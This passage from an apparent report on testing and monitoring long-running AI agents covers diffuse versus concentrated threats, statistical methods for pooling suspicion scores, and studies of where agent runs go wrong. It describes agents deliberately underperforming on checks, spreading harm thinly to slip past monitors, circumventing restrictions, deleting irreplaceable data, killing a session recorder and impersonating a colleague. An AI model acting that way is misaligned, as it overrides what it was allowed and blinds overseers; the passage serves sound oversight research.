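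The causes also differ in whether short tests can reveal them. If an agent deletes a record at random once in a hundred subtasks, a tester will find out by repeating a subtask a few hundred times. But a tester who always starts the agent fresh will never discover that it begins deleting freely only after it has 50 deletions in its history.

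## Harm spread over many acceptable steps

A long run can end badly even if no single step gives a judge much reason to object, as deleting a customer record would. Suppose the migration agent deliberately works a little worse than it could. Honest agents sometimes skip checks on doubtful records to save time, but this agent skips them slightly more often, always with a plausible reason. After eight hours the new database contains several thousand wrong entries, although each step was a decision that a careful engineer might have made.

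### Concentrated and diffuse threats

The agent that skips checks is a *diffuse threat* because it does serious harm through many actions, each of which is only weak evidence of bad intent. A *concentrated threat* does serious harm through one or a few actions, each highly incriminating if examined, such as a single command that copies the whole customer table to an outside server. In a risk report on its models, Anthropic lists diffuse "sandbagging" on safety research (deliberately doing the research worse than the model could) separately from targeted sabotage of that research.

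The distinction comes from Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment*. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters. That time must be much longer than people need to collect new data and retrain the system. An AI that answers routine customer questions may be in such a situation, but the migration agent is not if it can erase the only copy of the database with one command.

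In the formal version, no single decision can cause a loss greater than ρ, and k is the delay, in decisions, before retraining can account for a mistake. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, relative to a well-behaved system, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. With four times as many decisions, the permitted total doubles, so the permitted average loss per decision halves. The guarantee is of little use if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is large compared with everything at stake.

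Harm can accumulate even when the stakes are low enough to rule out a sudden catastrophe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI is doing, "the situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", because retraining corrects only the mistakes that somebody recognises.

Researchers who study how to supervise untrusted AI systems also divide failures by whether reviewers could examine the bad actions in time. In an *auditing failure*, reviewers examine a bad action but do not recognise it as bad. In a *concentrated failure*, the harm takes so few actions, or so little time, that reviewers have no chance to examine the actions first. A diffuse threat involves so many bad actions that even a small random sample will include some, so it can continue only if reviewers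 examine bad actions and approve them.

### How weak evidence adds up

Reviewers who cannot recognise one bad step may still recognise several hundred together. Suppose a judge gives every step a suspicion score, scaled so that an honest agent's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an agent with bad intent has a mean of 0.1. A single score barely helps distinguish the two agents, since the bad one scores higher in only 53% of comparisons.

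Now add up the scores of n steps. If the steps are independent, the honest agent's total has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √n, while the bad agent's total has an average of 0.1n. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

0.1n / √n = 0.1√n

This is 0.5 after 25 steps and 3 after 900. If the judge raises an alarm at a level that only 1% of honest totals exceed, it catches the bad agent 3% of the time after 25 steps and 75% after 900.

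Pass-or-fail verdicts on subtasks discard most of this evidence. Suppose the migration takes about 900 steps, or 28 in each of its 32 subtasks. To avoid rejecting honest work, a judge might fail a subtask only if its total is higher than 99.9% of honest totals. The honest agent then passes all 32 subtasks in 97% of migrations, and the bad agent does so in 85%. The bad agent's total for each subtask is only about half a standard deviation too high, and a pass does not record that difference. If the judge instead added up the 32 totals and accepted the same 3% rate of false alarms, the judge would catch the bad agent in 87% of migrations rather than 15%.

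Most of this loss comes from the strict threshold. If the judge failed every subtask whose total was above the honest average, the honest agent would fail half of its subtasks and the bad agent 70%. Counting failures would then separate the two by about 2.3 standard deviations, not much worse than 3. But that threshold rejects too much good work for an acceptance test, so a tester who also wants to tell the two agents apart has to keep the scores.

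### Sequential tests

These calculations fix the number of steps in advance, whereas a sequential test checks after each observation whether to stop. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives the standard example, which adds up the logarithms of likelihood ratios. Each ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the suspicion scores follow a bell curve, a step with score x adds 0.1x − 0.005 to the sum. On average, an honest step lowers the sum by 0.005 and a step by the bad agent raises it by 0.005.

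The tester concludes that the agent is bad if the sum reaches an upper limit, and that it is honest if the sum reaches a lower one. Until then, the tester keeps checking steps. For error rates of 1% in both directions, the limits are about 4.6 and −4.6. The test then takes about 900 steps on average, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 2,165.

Wald's test assumes that the agent is either honest throughout or bad throughout. An agent whose goal shifts in the sixth hour is neither. During the five honest hours the sum falls by about 2.8 on average, and it may even reach the lower limit and end the test. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for detecting such changes, the *cumulative sum*. In its usual form, the sum never falls below zero:

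Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Here wₜ is the weight of step t, for example 0.1x − 0.005. Evidence from the sixth hour then counts almost at once, however well the agent behaved before. But an honest agent's sum will also reach any upper limit by chance if the run is long enough, so the tester must choose an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Medical statisticians use the method to monitor surgeons, and they adjust it because some patients are more likely to die than others. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, describes a version in which the weight of a death depends on the patient's expected risk. If the test is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds 0.64 to the sum when the patient's risk was 5%, but only 0.29 when it was 50%. An agent's commands need the same adjustment. A deletion should count for less in a clean-up subtask, where honest agents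 delete a lot, than in a subtask about date formats.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applies such a test in hindsight to the elderly patients of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered many of them. The death of one elderly patient is rarely suspicious, but the test could have raised an alarm about the deaths as a group well before anyone identified Shipman as a murderer. Such an alarm shows that too many patients are dying, and somebody still has to find out why.

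*E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to agents. After every step, a model scores how likely the trajectory so far is to succeed. The method compares how probable this sequence of scores would be in a failing trajectory and in a successful one, and raises an alarm once the ratio reaches 1/α. With α at 1%, the sequence has to be 100 times as probable in a failing trajectory as in a successful one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the chance of ever flagging a successful trajectory is then at most α, whatever its length. The guarantee is somewhat weaker in practice, because the method has to estimate the ratio from past trajectories. These must be complete, so a team that has only run fifteen-minute subtasks has no data on scores from the sixth hour of a task.

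Related statistical methods can help a team that pools subtasks. If the team runs a conventional test after every subtask and stops as soon as the result looks significant, it will get too many false alarms. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that remain valid when the auditor uses the results so far to choose what to test next and stops at any time.

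### What can go wrong with the sum

The square root depends on the steps being independent, and the steps of one episode usually aren't. An old database may require odd-looking commands throughout, which raises all the scores a little even when the agent is honest. If every two steps have a correlation of r, the separation is

0.1√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.01, the separation after 900 steps is 0.95 instead of 3, and it can never exceed 1. If the 32 subtasks come from 32 different databases, only steps within the same subtask are correlated, and the separation is about 2.7. One long episode is then much weaker evidence about the agent's general tendencies than the same number of steps from many short tests. However, the pooled subtasks cannot show whether this particular migration went badly.

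The tester also has to know how an honest agent would score on the same work. If the tester's estimate of that score is 0.1 too low, an honest agent looks exactly like a bad one. More steps make this worse, because the error accumulates as fast as real evidence would.

A deliberate agent can also spread the harm more thinly. Suppose suspicion is proportional to harm, and the agent can do all the damage it wants over 900 steps, raising each step's suspicion score by 0.1. If it spreads the same damage over 3,600 steps, each score rises by only 0.025, and the separation falls from 3 to 1.5. A longer run therefore gives the judge more evidence if the agent keeps doing harm at the same rate, but less if it spreads a fixed amount of harm over more steps.

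A developer who trains a model to score steps needs labeled examples, but the steps of a malicious task are hard to label. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which studies command-line agents, explains that labeling every step harmful would confuse the purpose of the task with what each action does, while labeling the preparatory steps harmless may understate their risk. The paper labels a step harmful only if it directly carries out an attack or is harmful in itself, and it warns that the remaining steps are not risk-free. It also tests labels that look ahead to later harmful steps. For a diffuse threat, labels that cover only the attack itself could teach the scoring model that slightly suspicious steps are ordinary, which would remove the evidence the judge is supposed to add up.

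### Harm that adds up and harm that lies in the combination

Each skipped check leaves a few wrong entries, whatever the agent does elsewhere, so the damage adds up. If the agent skips checks as often in a fresh fifteen-minute subtask as in an eight-hour run, a tester can detect the problem by pooling graded scores from many subtasks, without running full episodes.

Pooling cannot reveal the altered billing records from the earlier example. Honest agents also have good reasons to copy a table, round the amounts in the copy or replace an original, so these steps need not raise the suspicion score. The shift is then 0 instead of 0.1, and 0 × √n is 0 however many subtasks a tester pools. The harm comes from doing all three steps to the same table in this order, which changes what customers owe. Such combinations are one reason some failed runs contain no single decisive mistake.

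*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate computer programs on tasks designed to produce this kind of harm. In each task, the instruction and every screen the agent sees are harmless on their own, but the action is harmful given all of them together. Each task depends on a fact about a person, a fact about an object, and a fact that connects them, each on a different page. In an invented example, an agent orders a snack for a colleague. One page mentions her nut allergy, another lists an additive in the snack, and a third explains that the additive comes from nuts.

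Each *SEAM* task has a harmless twin, in which one fact about the object is different and the action is safe. Comparing the two versions shows whether an agent notices the harm or simply refuses everything. For a sample of 36 of these conflicts, two human annotators declined to carry out the harmful versions as asked in all 144 judgments and completed the harmless twin in 71 of 72. The shortest solutions take only 10 to 12 steps, so a combination of steps can be harmful even when the steps are not hours apart.

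Christiano's argument includes a way of dividing even this kind of harm among the steps. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the AI does y at step t and behaves well from then on. The total loss is the sum, over all steps, of

Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)

where yₜ is what the AI did and y*ₜ is what a well-behaved AI would have done. By this measure harm always adds up. In the billing example, copying and rounding cost nothing, because a well-behaved agent could still leave the original table alone. The replacement accounts for the whole loss. But to calculate that loss, the judge has to know that the copy contains rounded amounts. Whether harm "lies in the combination" therefore depends partly on what the judge can see.

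Harm that adds up over many steps can also begin only in situations that a long run creates, as with the agent that deletes records freely once its history contains many deletions. A tester who pools scores from fresh subtasks will see no shift, because those subtasks start without that history. The tester can detect the harm by pooling scores from pieces of real eight-hour runs, which include the late behaviour.

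| Harm | Pooled scores from subtasks run separately | Pooled scores from pieces of whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up at the same rate everywhere | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Adds up, but begins only late in a run | Cannot | Can reveal it |
| Lies in the combination of steps | Cannot | Only if the judge of a piece also sees the relevant earlier state |

### Concentrated threats need an opportunity

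One step can expose a concentrated threat, so a short test can catch it, but only if the subtask gives the agent the opportunity to do the harm. To copy the customer table to an outside server, the agent needs a full table, an open network connection and a login for the server. In the real migration, it may not have all of these until the seventh hour. If a tester runs all 32 subtasks on sample data without a network, the agent passes every test because it cannot copy the table in any of them.

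A tester who knows about the danger can stage the opportunity in a short test, but then has to repeat the test many times. If the agent never does the harm in 300 independent tests, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one in a hundred opportunities.

The tester also has to combine the scores differently. The table below again assumes 900 independent steps with bell-shaped scores, and alarms that go off in 1% of honest episodes. It shows how often each alarm catches an agent that takes one very suspicious step and an agent that is slightly suspicious at every step.

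| Alarm goes off if | One score raised by 6 | All 900 scores raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| any single score exceeds 4.24 | 96% | 1.6% |
| the total exceeds 70 | 1.7% | 75% |

An alarm on the total score over 900 steps will almost always miss a single bad step, however incriminating, because one step barely changes the total. A slight shift across many steps rarely produces an extreme score, so an alarm on individual scores is unlikely to detect it. A tester can use both alarms.

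### Code that gets worse with every change

Harm can also build up without any bad intent. A programmer who needs a new feature quickly may add another special case to a long function. The change works, and a reviewer approves it. After fifty such changes, the function may be too complicated to alter safely.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this by having 15 models build programs in stages. It has 36 problems with three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in total. At each checkpoint the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent writes a search tool for Python files, extends it to JavaScript and C++, adds more advanced kinds of search, and finally adds support for Go, Rust and Java. Code that handles only Python is a reasonable response to the first specification, and becomes a problem only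 when the agent has to support other languages.

Orlanski and colleagues define *structural erosion* as the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths. They calculate each function's complexity by multiplying its number of independent paths by the square root of its length. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

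Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018). However, the agents were also failing tests while the code decayed. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, and no agent solved a whole problem. The low correlation shows that the tests were a poor guide to the code's structure, but it also leaves doubt about how much damage erosion does. Erosion predicted the cost of the next checkpoint only weakly (a correlation of 0.167), while code length predicted it much better (0.502).

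Human programmers' code deteriorates too. Erosion rose in 53% of the 473 open-source projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined for comparison. They report that erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as per commit (a saved set of changes) in the human code. This comparison probably overstates the difference, since a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program and a commit may change a few lines of an old one.

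The numbers resemble those in the suspicion-score example. Erosion in the agents' programs increased by an average of 0.026 per checkpoint, while the standard deviation across all the agents' checkpoints was 0.20. Nobody could detect such a small change by looking at one program once, but a tester can measure erosion before and after many single changes and average the differences. If agents add as much erosion to clean code as to their own, this average would predict the long-term decline without any long runs. If they write worse code when they start from worse code, the average would underestimate the decline. *SlopCodeBench* does not show which is true, because its agents always built on their own work.

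A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested with such prompts, the code started better but generally kept deteriorating at about the same rate. GPT-5.4 was an exception, with code that improved over the run. A tester who looked only at the first checkpoint would see the better start and could easily assume that the prompt had also stopped the decline.

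### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had given some staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model sometimes pursued its tasks in unauthorised ways, including by getting around its restrictions. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access.

OpenAI concluded that controls that allow or block one action at a time were no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user. It also built new evaluations from the incidents, gave users a better view of long sessions, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs.

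To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

The account is good evidence that the earlier evaluations missed something, since the failures occurred in actual use. It is weaker evidence that trajectory-level monitoring solves the problem, because OpenAI gave no detection or false-alarm rates and chose the replays from incidents it already knew about. OpenAI also changed the model and the safeguards at the same time, so the monitor may not be the reason there were fewer problems in the following weeks. The published incidents also don't test the monitor against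 a diffuse threat, because each involves a few telling actions rather than hundreds of slightly suspicious ones.

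## What complete records reveal, and how much of it judges find

A judge with the complete record of a run can compare steps that are hours apart, but may still miss what the comparison would show. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied both what complete records contain and what judges find in them in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 runs, made up of 1,851 command-line tasks (which they call computer use), 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. The command-line tasks and repairs average about 30 steps, with a maximum of 200, and the analyses average about ten. People marked the first mistake in each run.

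### Mistakes, recoveries and silent failures

A step counts as a mistake only if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong given what it knew at the time and that leads the task away from a solution. Reading a file is therefore never a mistake. The migration agent makes a mistake if it converts customer numbers to integers after seeing some with leading zeros. If the only such numbers were in rows it had no reason to look at, the same conversion is not a mistake, although it does the same damage.

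An agent recovers if it solves the task despite a mistake, whether or not it notices the mistake. A failure is *silent* if the run doesn't solve the task but its last step is not a mistake. For example, an agent that loses the zeros early in the migration might finish by rebuilding the indexes correctly. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two annotators' kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake, so the labels are fairly reliable but not exact.

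### What follows the first mistake

Agents never recovered in 69.5% of the 1,122 runs with a mistake. This average mostly reflects command-line tasks, where agents solved 19% of tasks after a mistake, compared with 72% in software rep

air. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because tests show agents when they have made an error and when they have fixed it. They call the recovery results "directional" because the samples are smaller than those for their other findings.

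In *Failure as a Process*, which covers 1,794 command-line runs, about 27% of the runs with an error recovered, close to the 30.5% in Rahman and colleagues' data. Of its successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, but this doesn't contradict the lower recovery rate because it leaves out the runs that failed. The two studies share a task collection and several models, so they are not fully independent.

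Mistakes also tend to follow other mistakes. In software repairs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, much as in the invented 30-step example. In command-line tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread from step to step. But part of the increase arises simply because fewer than half of the runs contain all the mistakes. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that if mistakes fell at random within those runs, a mistake would be followed by another about 10% of the time in software repairs and 22% in command-line tasks. The rest of the increase could come from errors carried over from earlier steps or from large differences in difficulty among the flawed runs.

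The annotators found no turning point in 588 of the failed runs, or about 43%. Rahman and colleagues call these failures diffuse and say they build up gradually. But by their definitions, a run without a first mistake has no incorrect steps, so a perfect judge of single steps would pass every step in all 588. Some of these failures may have built up over several weak decisions, while others may have followed a reasonable choice that turned out badly. *Failure as a Process* supports the second possibility, since its annotators looked back from the outcome and marked a decisive error in every failed run.

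Among failed software and command-line runs, 84.1% were silent, so someone who judged only the last step would pass about five failures in six. Probably about half of these silent failures had no marked mistake at all, which makes them silent by definition. The figure therefore doesn't mean that agents usually make a mistake and then cover it up.

### Damage in runs that passed

Complete records also reveal harm in successful runs. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent building a software project got an error message that the disk was full. It deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the build, and the test scored the run as solved. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

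If the subtask were run separately, the disk would probably have enough free space, so the agent would have no reason to delete anything. Running the whole task creates the danger, but the final test doesn't reveal the damage because it only checks the project.

Rahman and colleagues used model judges to search all the runs for unsafe actions. One judge flagged 65 actions, all unnecessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. Agents overwrote files, deleted data and destroyed databases, and one killed the process that was recording its session. Depending on the judge, only 3 to 14 of roughly 1,100 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action.

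More than half of the flagged actions (54%) were on steps that human annotators had labeled correct. The annotators had the complete record, but they were looking for decisions that led away from a solution, so their labels are weak evidence of whether a step was safe. Deleting a large directory to make room for a build, for example, can bring the agent closer to a solution even if the deletion is unsafe.

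### Evidence that agents had and did not use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else, so Alex never received it, and the agent waited for 81 turns. A judge who saw only some of those turns would see an agent patiently waiting for a reply, because the mistakes happened earlier.

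Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents to find out how common such contradictions are. In the 88 runs where they could measure the fault's position, it entered at a median of 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the fault appeared in the trajectory before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, a checking agent noted that distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

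This neglect is partly a result of sampling only failed runs, since agents that use contrary evidence to correct a mistake are more likely to succeed. The same sampling problem affects the finding that no response to a suspected problem fully removed the error. *Failure as a Process* found signs of an error in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones, presumably counting only runs where a sign appeared.

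Noticing a mistake may not be enough for an agent to recover from it. In Rahman and colleagues' software repairs, agents recovered from 76% of first mistakes whether or not they noticed them. In command-line tasks, they recovered from 18% of those they noticed and 16% of those they didn't. Wang, Wen and colleagues offer a possible reason. When an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop, it often changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

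The 95-run study is weaker evidence than the two larger ones. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and Wang, Wen and colleagues do not report checking its answers against human annotators' answers to the same questions. The fault origins Claude identified were within one step of existing human labels in 59% of the 88 runs, but those labels mark the decisive step, which can come later than the origin. The study also provides little evidence about eight-hour tasks, because 59 of the 95 runs come from a set with a median of nine steps.

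Whether faults enter early also depends on the task. In *Failure as a Process*, the median decisive error was at step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Rahman and colleagues' benchmark shows a similar pattern for command-line tasks, but in software repairs the median first mistake was at step 14, in failed runs with a median length of 23. A judge who read only the first quarter of those repair runs would usually stop before the first mistake.

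Wang, Wen and colleagues made one of their strongest findings without relying on judgment, by searching the raw records of 58 long runs in *Who&When*, a collection of failures by agent teams. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the collection had the full records, but in 21 of those 25 runs they wrongly blamed an agent other than the coordinator.

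### How well judges find the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark from 1,423 runs and tested six frontier models as judges. Each judge received the task and the whole trajectory and had to name the first mistake or report that there was none. On failed software repairs, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the exact step in 26.8% of runs. On failed command-line tasks, the best judge, GPT-5.5, found it in 32.3%. Newer models may do better.

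The judges often picked a step close to the first mistake. When Rahman and colleagues accepted answers within three steps of it, GPT-5.5's accuracy on software repairs rose from 21.9% to 48.7%. An approximate location would help an engineer decide where to start reading, but it would be less useful in a system that has to stop an agent before a particular command.

Rahman and colleagues think detecting that a run failed is much easier than finding the mistake, but their results on long tasks give limited support for this. The table shows how often two of the judges reported a mistake in failed and in correct runs. The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and numbers of runs.

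| Judge | Domain | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Software repairs | 82% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | Command-line tasks | 98% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | Biological analyses | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software repairs | 32% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Command-line tasks | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Biological analyses | 58% | 0% |

On command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 caught almost every failure, but it also flagged four in five of the correct runs. Both judges were much better at telling failed runs from correct ones on the short biological analyses, although there were only 102 of these.

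Rahman and colleagues conclude that detection does not get harder with length. They rely on the F1 score, which combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of the runs it flags that did fail. The best F1 was about 88% on command-line tasks and 70% on software repairs, although the runs are similarly long. But 75% of the command-line runs in the benchmark had failed, compared with 51% of the repairs. A judge that called every run a failure would score 86% and 68%, so the gap in F1 comes mainly from the difference in failure rates.

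Judging a run while it is still going is harder because the judge doesn't yet have the complete record. In *Failure as a Process*, a model read the beginnings of 600 runs and had to say whether each had already passed the point after which the agent never recovered. It caught 18.2% of the failures when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was given the task's main requirements. Even with the requirements, its alarms usually came too late to prevent the failure. The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the detection rate from 3% to 22%. A judge who sees one subtask without the company's opening message also lacks the main requirements.

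### Accuracy on longer runs

Rahman and colleagues' judges found the exact mistake in up to 63.2% of the short biological analyses but in no more than a third of the longer runs. The domains also differ in ways other than length, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of length. Rahman and colleagues state that judges also did worst on the longest runs within each domain, but they give no figures.

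*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports how well models judge the steps of complete runs. People labelled every step in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful, and 20 models then tried to reproduce the labels. After an error, every later step that depended on it was also labelled harmful until the agent corrected the error. The best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first error or recognised that there was none. This second score is not comparable with the results on TRAVERSE because it includes error-free runs.

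On the longest quarter of runs in each task set, accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy on individual steps fell by only 4 to 13 points. Even these runs were short compared with an eight-hour migration. Runs averaged 8.5 steps overall, and in one set of questions the longest quarter began at four or five steps. Length may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. In most of the task sets, failed runs were longer than successful ones, and the judges tended to label steps as helpful, which does little harm to their accuracy on error-free runs but makes them miss errors in the others.

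Longer runs also contain more errors that a judge could mistake for the decisive one. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was decisive. The agents later repaired more than half of the errors. To find the decisive error, a judge has to follow what happened to each one, which a list of suspicious steps doesn't show. On average, seven models did this less accurately as runs got longer.

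Specialised methods have the same difficulty. *DeFA* (2026), which uses the dependencies between steps, found the decisive step in 45.8% of *Who&When* runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Some of those answers may count as wrong because the collection's labels omit the content-filter crashes. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that accuracy did not decline steadily with length among the shorter runs in the same collection, though a small judge model did especially badly on very long ones.

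### A small verifier trained on the labels

In response to the poor results, Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier (a model trained to check other models' work) with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 software and command-line runs. Scout first learned to imitate written analyses that agreed with the human labels. It then wrote its own analyses and was rewarded when its verdicts matched the labels.

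Most steps are correct, even in failed runs, so a verifier can look accurate while never finding a mistake. For the main part of the reward, Rahman and colleagues multiply the verifier's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong steps, so a verifier that calls every step correct scores zero. Averaging the two accuracies would give it 0.5. A smaller part of the reward depends on whether Scout's overall verdict on the run is right.

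They report that Scout locates first mistakes better than much larger models, and that this ability carries over to the biological analyses, which were not in its training data. Their most detailed results are for a different use, choosing the best of several attempts at the same task. On 89 command-line tasks, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 500 software repairs, Scout reached 78.0% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 77.4%, a difference of only three tasks.

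These results show that a small model can learn to recognise good runs, at least on tasks like those it trained on, but not that it can find the step where a run went wrong. Choosing among attempts also requires that the agent can safely repeat the task. A company could have an agent migrate five copies of its database and keep the best result. Even a good verifier wouldn't help if the agent had only one copy and deleted it on the first attempt.

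### Reading the whole record in pieces

A judge can assess a complete record in parts. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge each model call and tool call separately, sometimes with neighbouring calls for context, and combined the verdicts. GPT-5.4 also judged the run as a whole. Compared with reading everything at once, this raised the share of flagged calls that contained an error from 29% to 82% on research questions and from 7% to 86% on software repairs.

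The gain is smaller than it looks because that measure ignores errors the judge misses, so a judge can score well by flagging only obvious ones. A measure that also counts missed errors, but scores only the type of error and not its location, rose from 0.43 to 0.55 and from 0.50 to 0.70. Madvil and colleagues also work for a company that sells evaluation tools. Still, their result makes it doubtful that judges should always read a long run in one go.

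Some failures were visible only in the whole run. In one example, an agent had to find airflow figures in a video and ended up inventing them. Judging the calls separately revealed the invented figures and a badly formed tool call. Judging the whole run missed the badly formed call but revealed the invented figures and two problems that judging the calls separately had missed: none of the agent's searches had produced relevant evidence, and the agent kept repeating failed attempts.

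The complete record is necessary for finding some failures but rarely sufficient, partly because what a judge finds depends on what it is asked. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with scripted customer-service runs of about six steps. Each faulty run was a copy of a correct one with a single fault inserted. In 200 of the faulty runs, the fault (for example, a refund without the required eligibility check) did not change the agent's final reply to the customer.

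A model told to check each step flagged all 200 of these runs and none of the 100 correct ones. When the same model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between the share of faulty runs it flagged and the share of their correct originals fell from 100 percentage points to 69. But when told to check each step, the model usually missed promises that Mohammadi had added to the reply and that nothing in the run supported. Even on these short runs, the model did not find every kind of fault under either instruction.

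A judge that does well on short runs may do worse on long ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so a tester cannot assume that rates measured on one agent hold for another. The argument is mathematical and still needs to be tested with real judges. If it is right, a team that has checked its judge against human judgments on fifteen-minute subtasks still doesn't know how often it will miss a failure in an eight-hour migration.

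## When the working system is split too

A company can split an eight-hour database migration into 32 fifteen-minute sessions. It can start each session with a fresh agent that has just read the rule about billing records, and check and repair the database before the next session begins. No agent then has a long history of its own mistakes to imitate, no summary can drop the rule, and no judge has to search hundreds of steps for the first mistake. The split test is accurate for this system. A test in which a single agent does the whole migration would show failures that do not occur in the company's system.

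Checked handovers also allow retries, which can greatly increase the share of migrations finished. Without retries, an agent that independently passes each subtask 95% of the time finishes 19% of migrations. Suppose the company checks the database after every session and, if the work is wrong, restores a copy and reruns the session, up to three attempts in total. If the check catches every failure and the attempts are independent, the company finishes 99.6% of its migrations. If the check misses one failure in ten, that falls to 84%.

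### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes splitting to its extreme. The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

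Meyerson and colleagues' system makes separate model calls for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting positions. The software copies both into the next prompt, which contains nothing else from the run.

For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. This is a form of Wald's sequential test, with votes as the observations. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

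1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a model gets 99.9% of moves right and the system accepts its first answer each time, the system is practically certain to fail somewhere in a million moves. With a required lead of two votes, it solves the puzzle 35% of the time, and with a lead of three, 99.9% of the time. Each additional vote in the required lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves, s. The total number of votes therefore grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of moves.

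Voting works this cheaply only on small pieces, because the system counts votes by matching identical answers. If the model got 99% of moves right and had to write 1,000 moves per call, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the same reliability would then cost more than 10,000 times as much.

The system also throws away answers that are longer than 750 tokens or have the wrong format, since these suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

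The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One perfect run cannot establish a success rate, but the number of undecided moves also fell from round to round about as fast as the theory predicts.

Meyerson and colleagues chose the model and the size of the lead with a split test. They gave models randomly selected moves to make, each from a correct position and with a fresh context. The test predicted the full run well because the working system also starts each move with a fresh context and, as long as the votes have been correct, from a correct position.

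### What the puzzle makes easy

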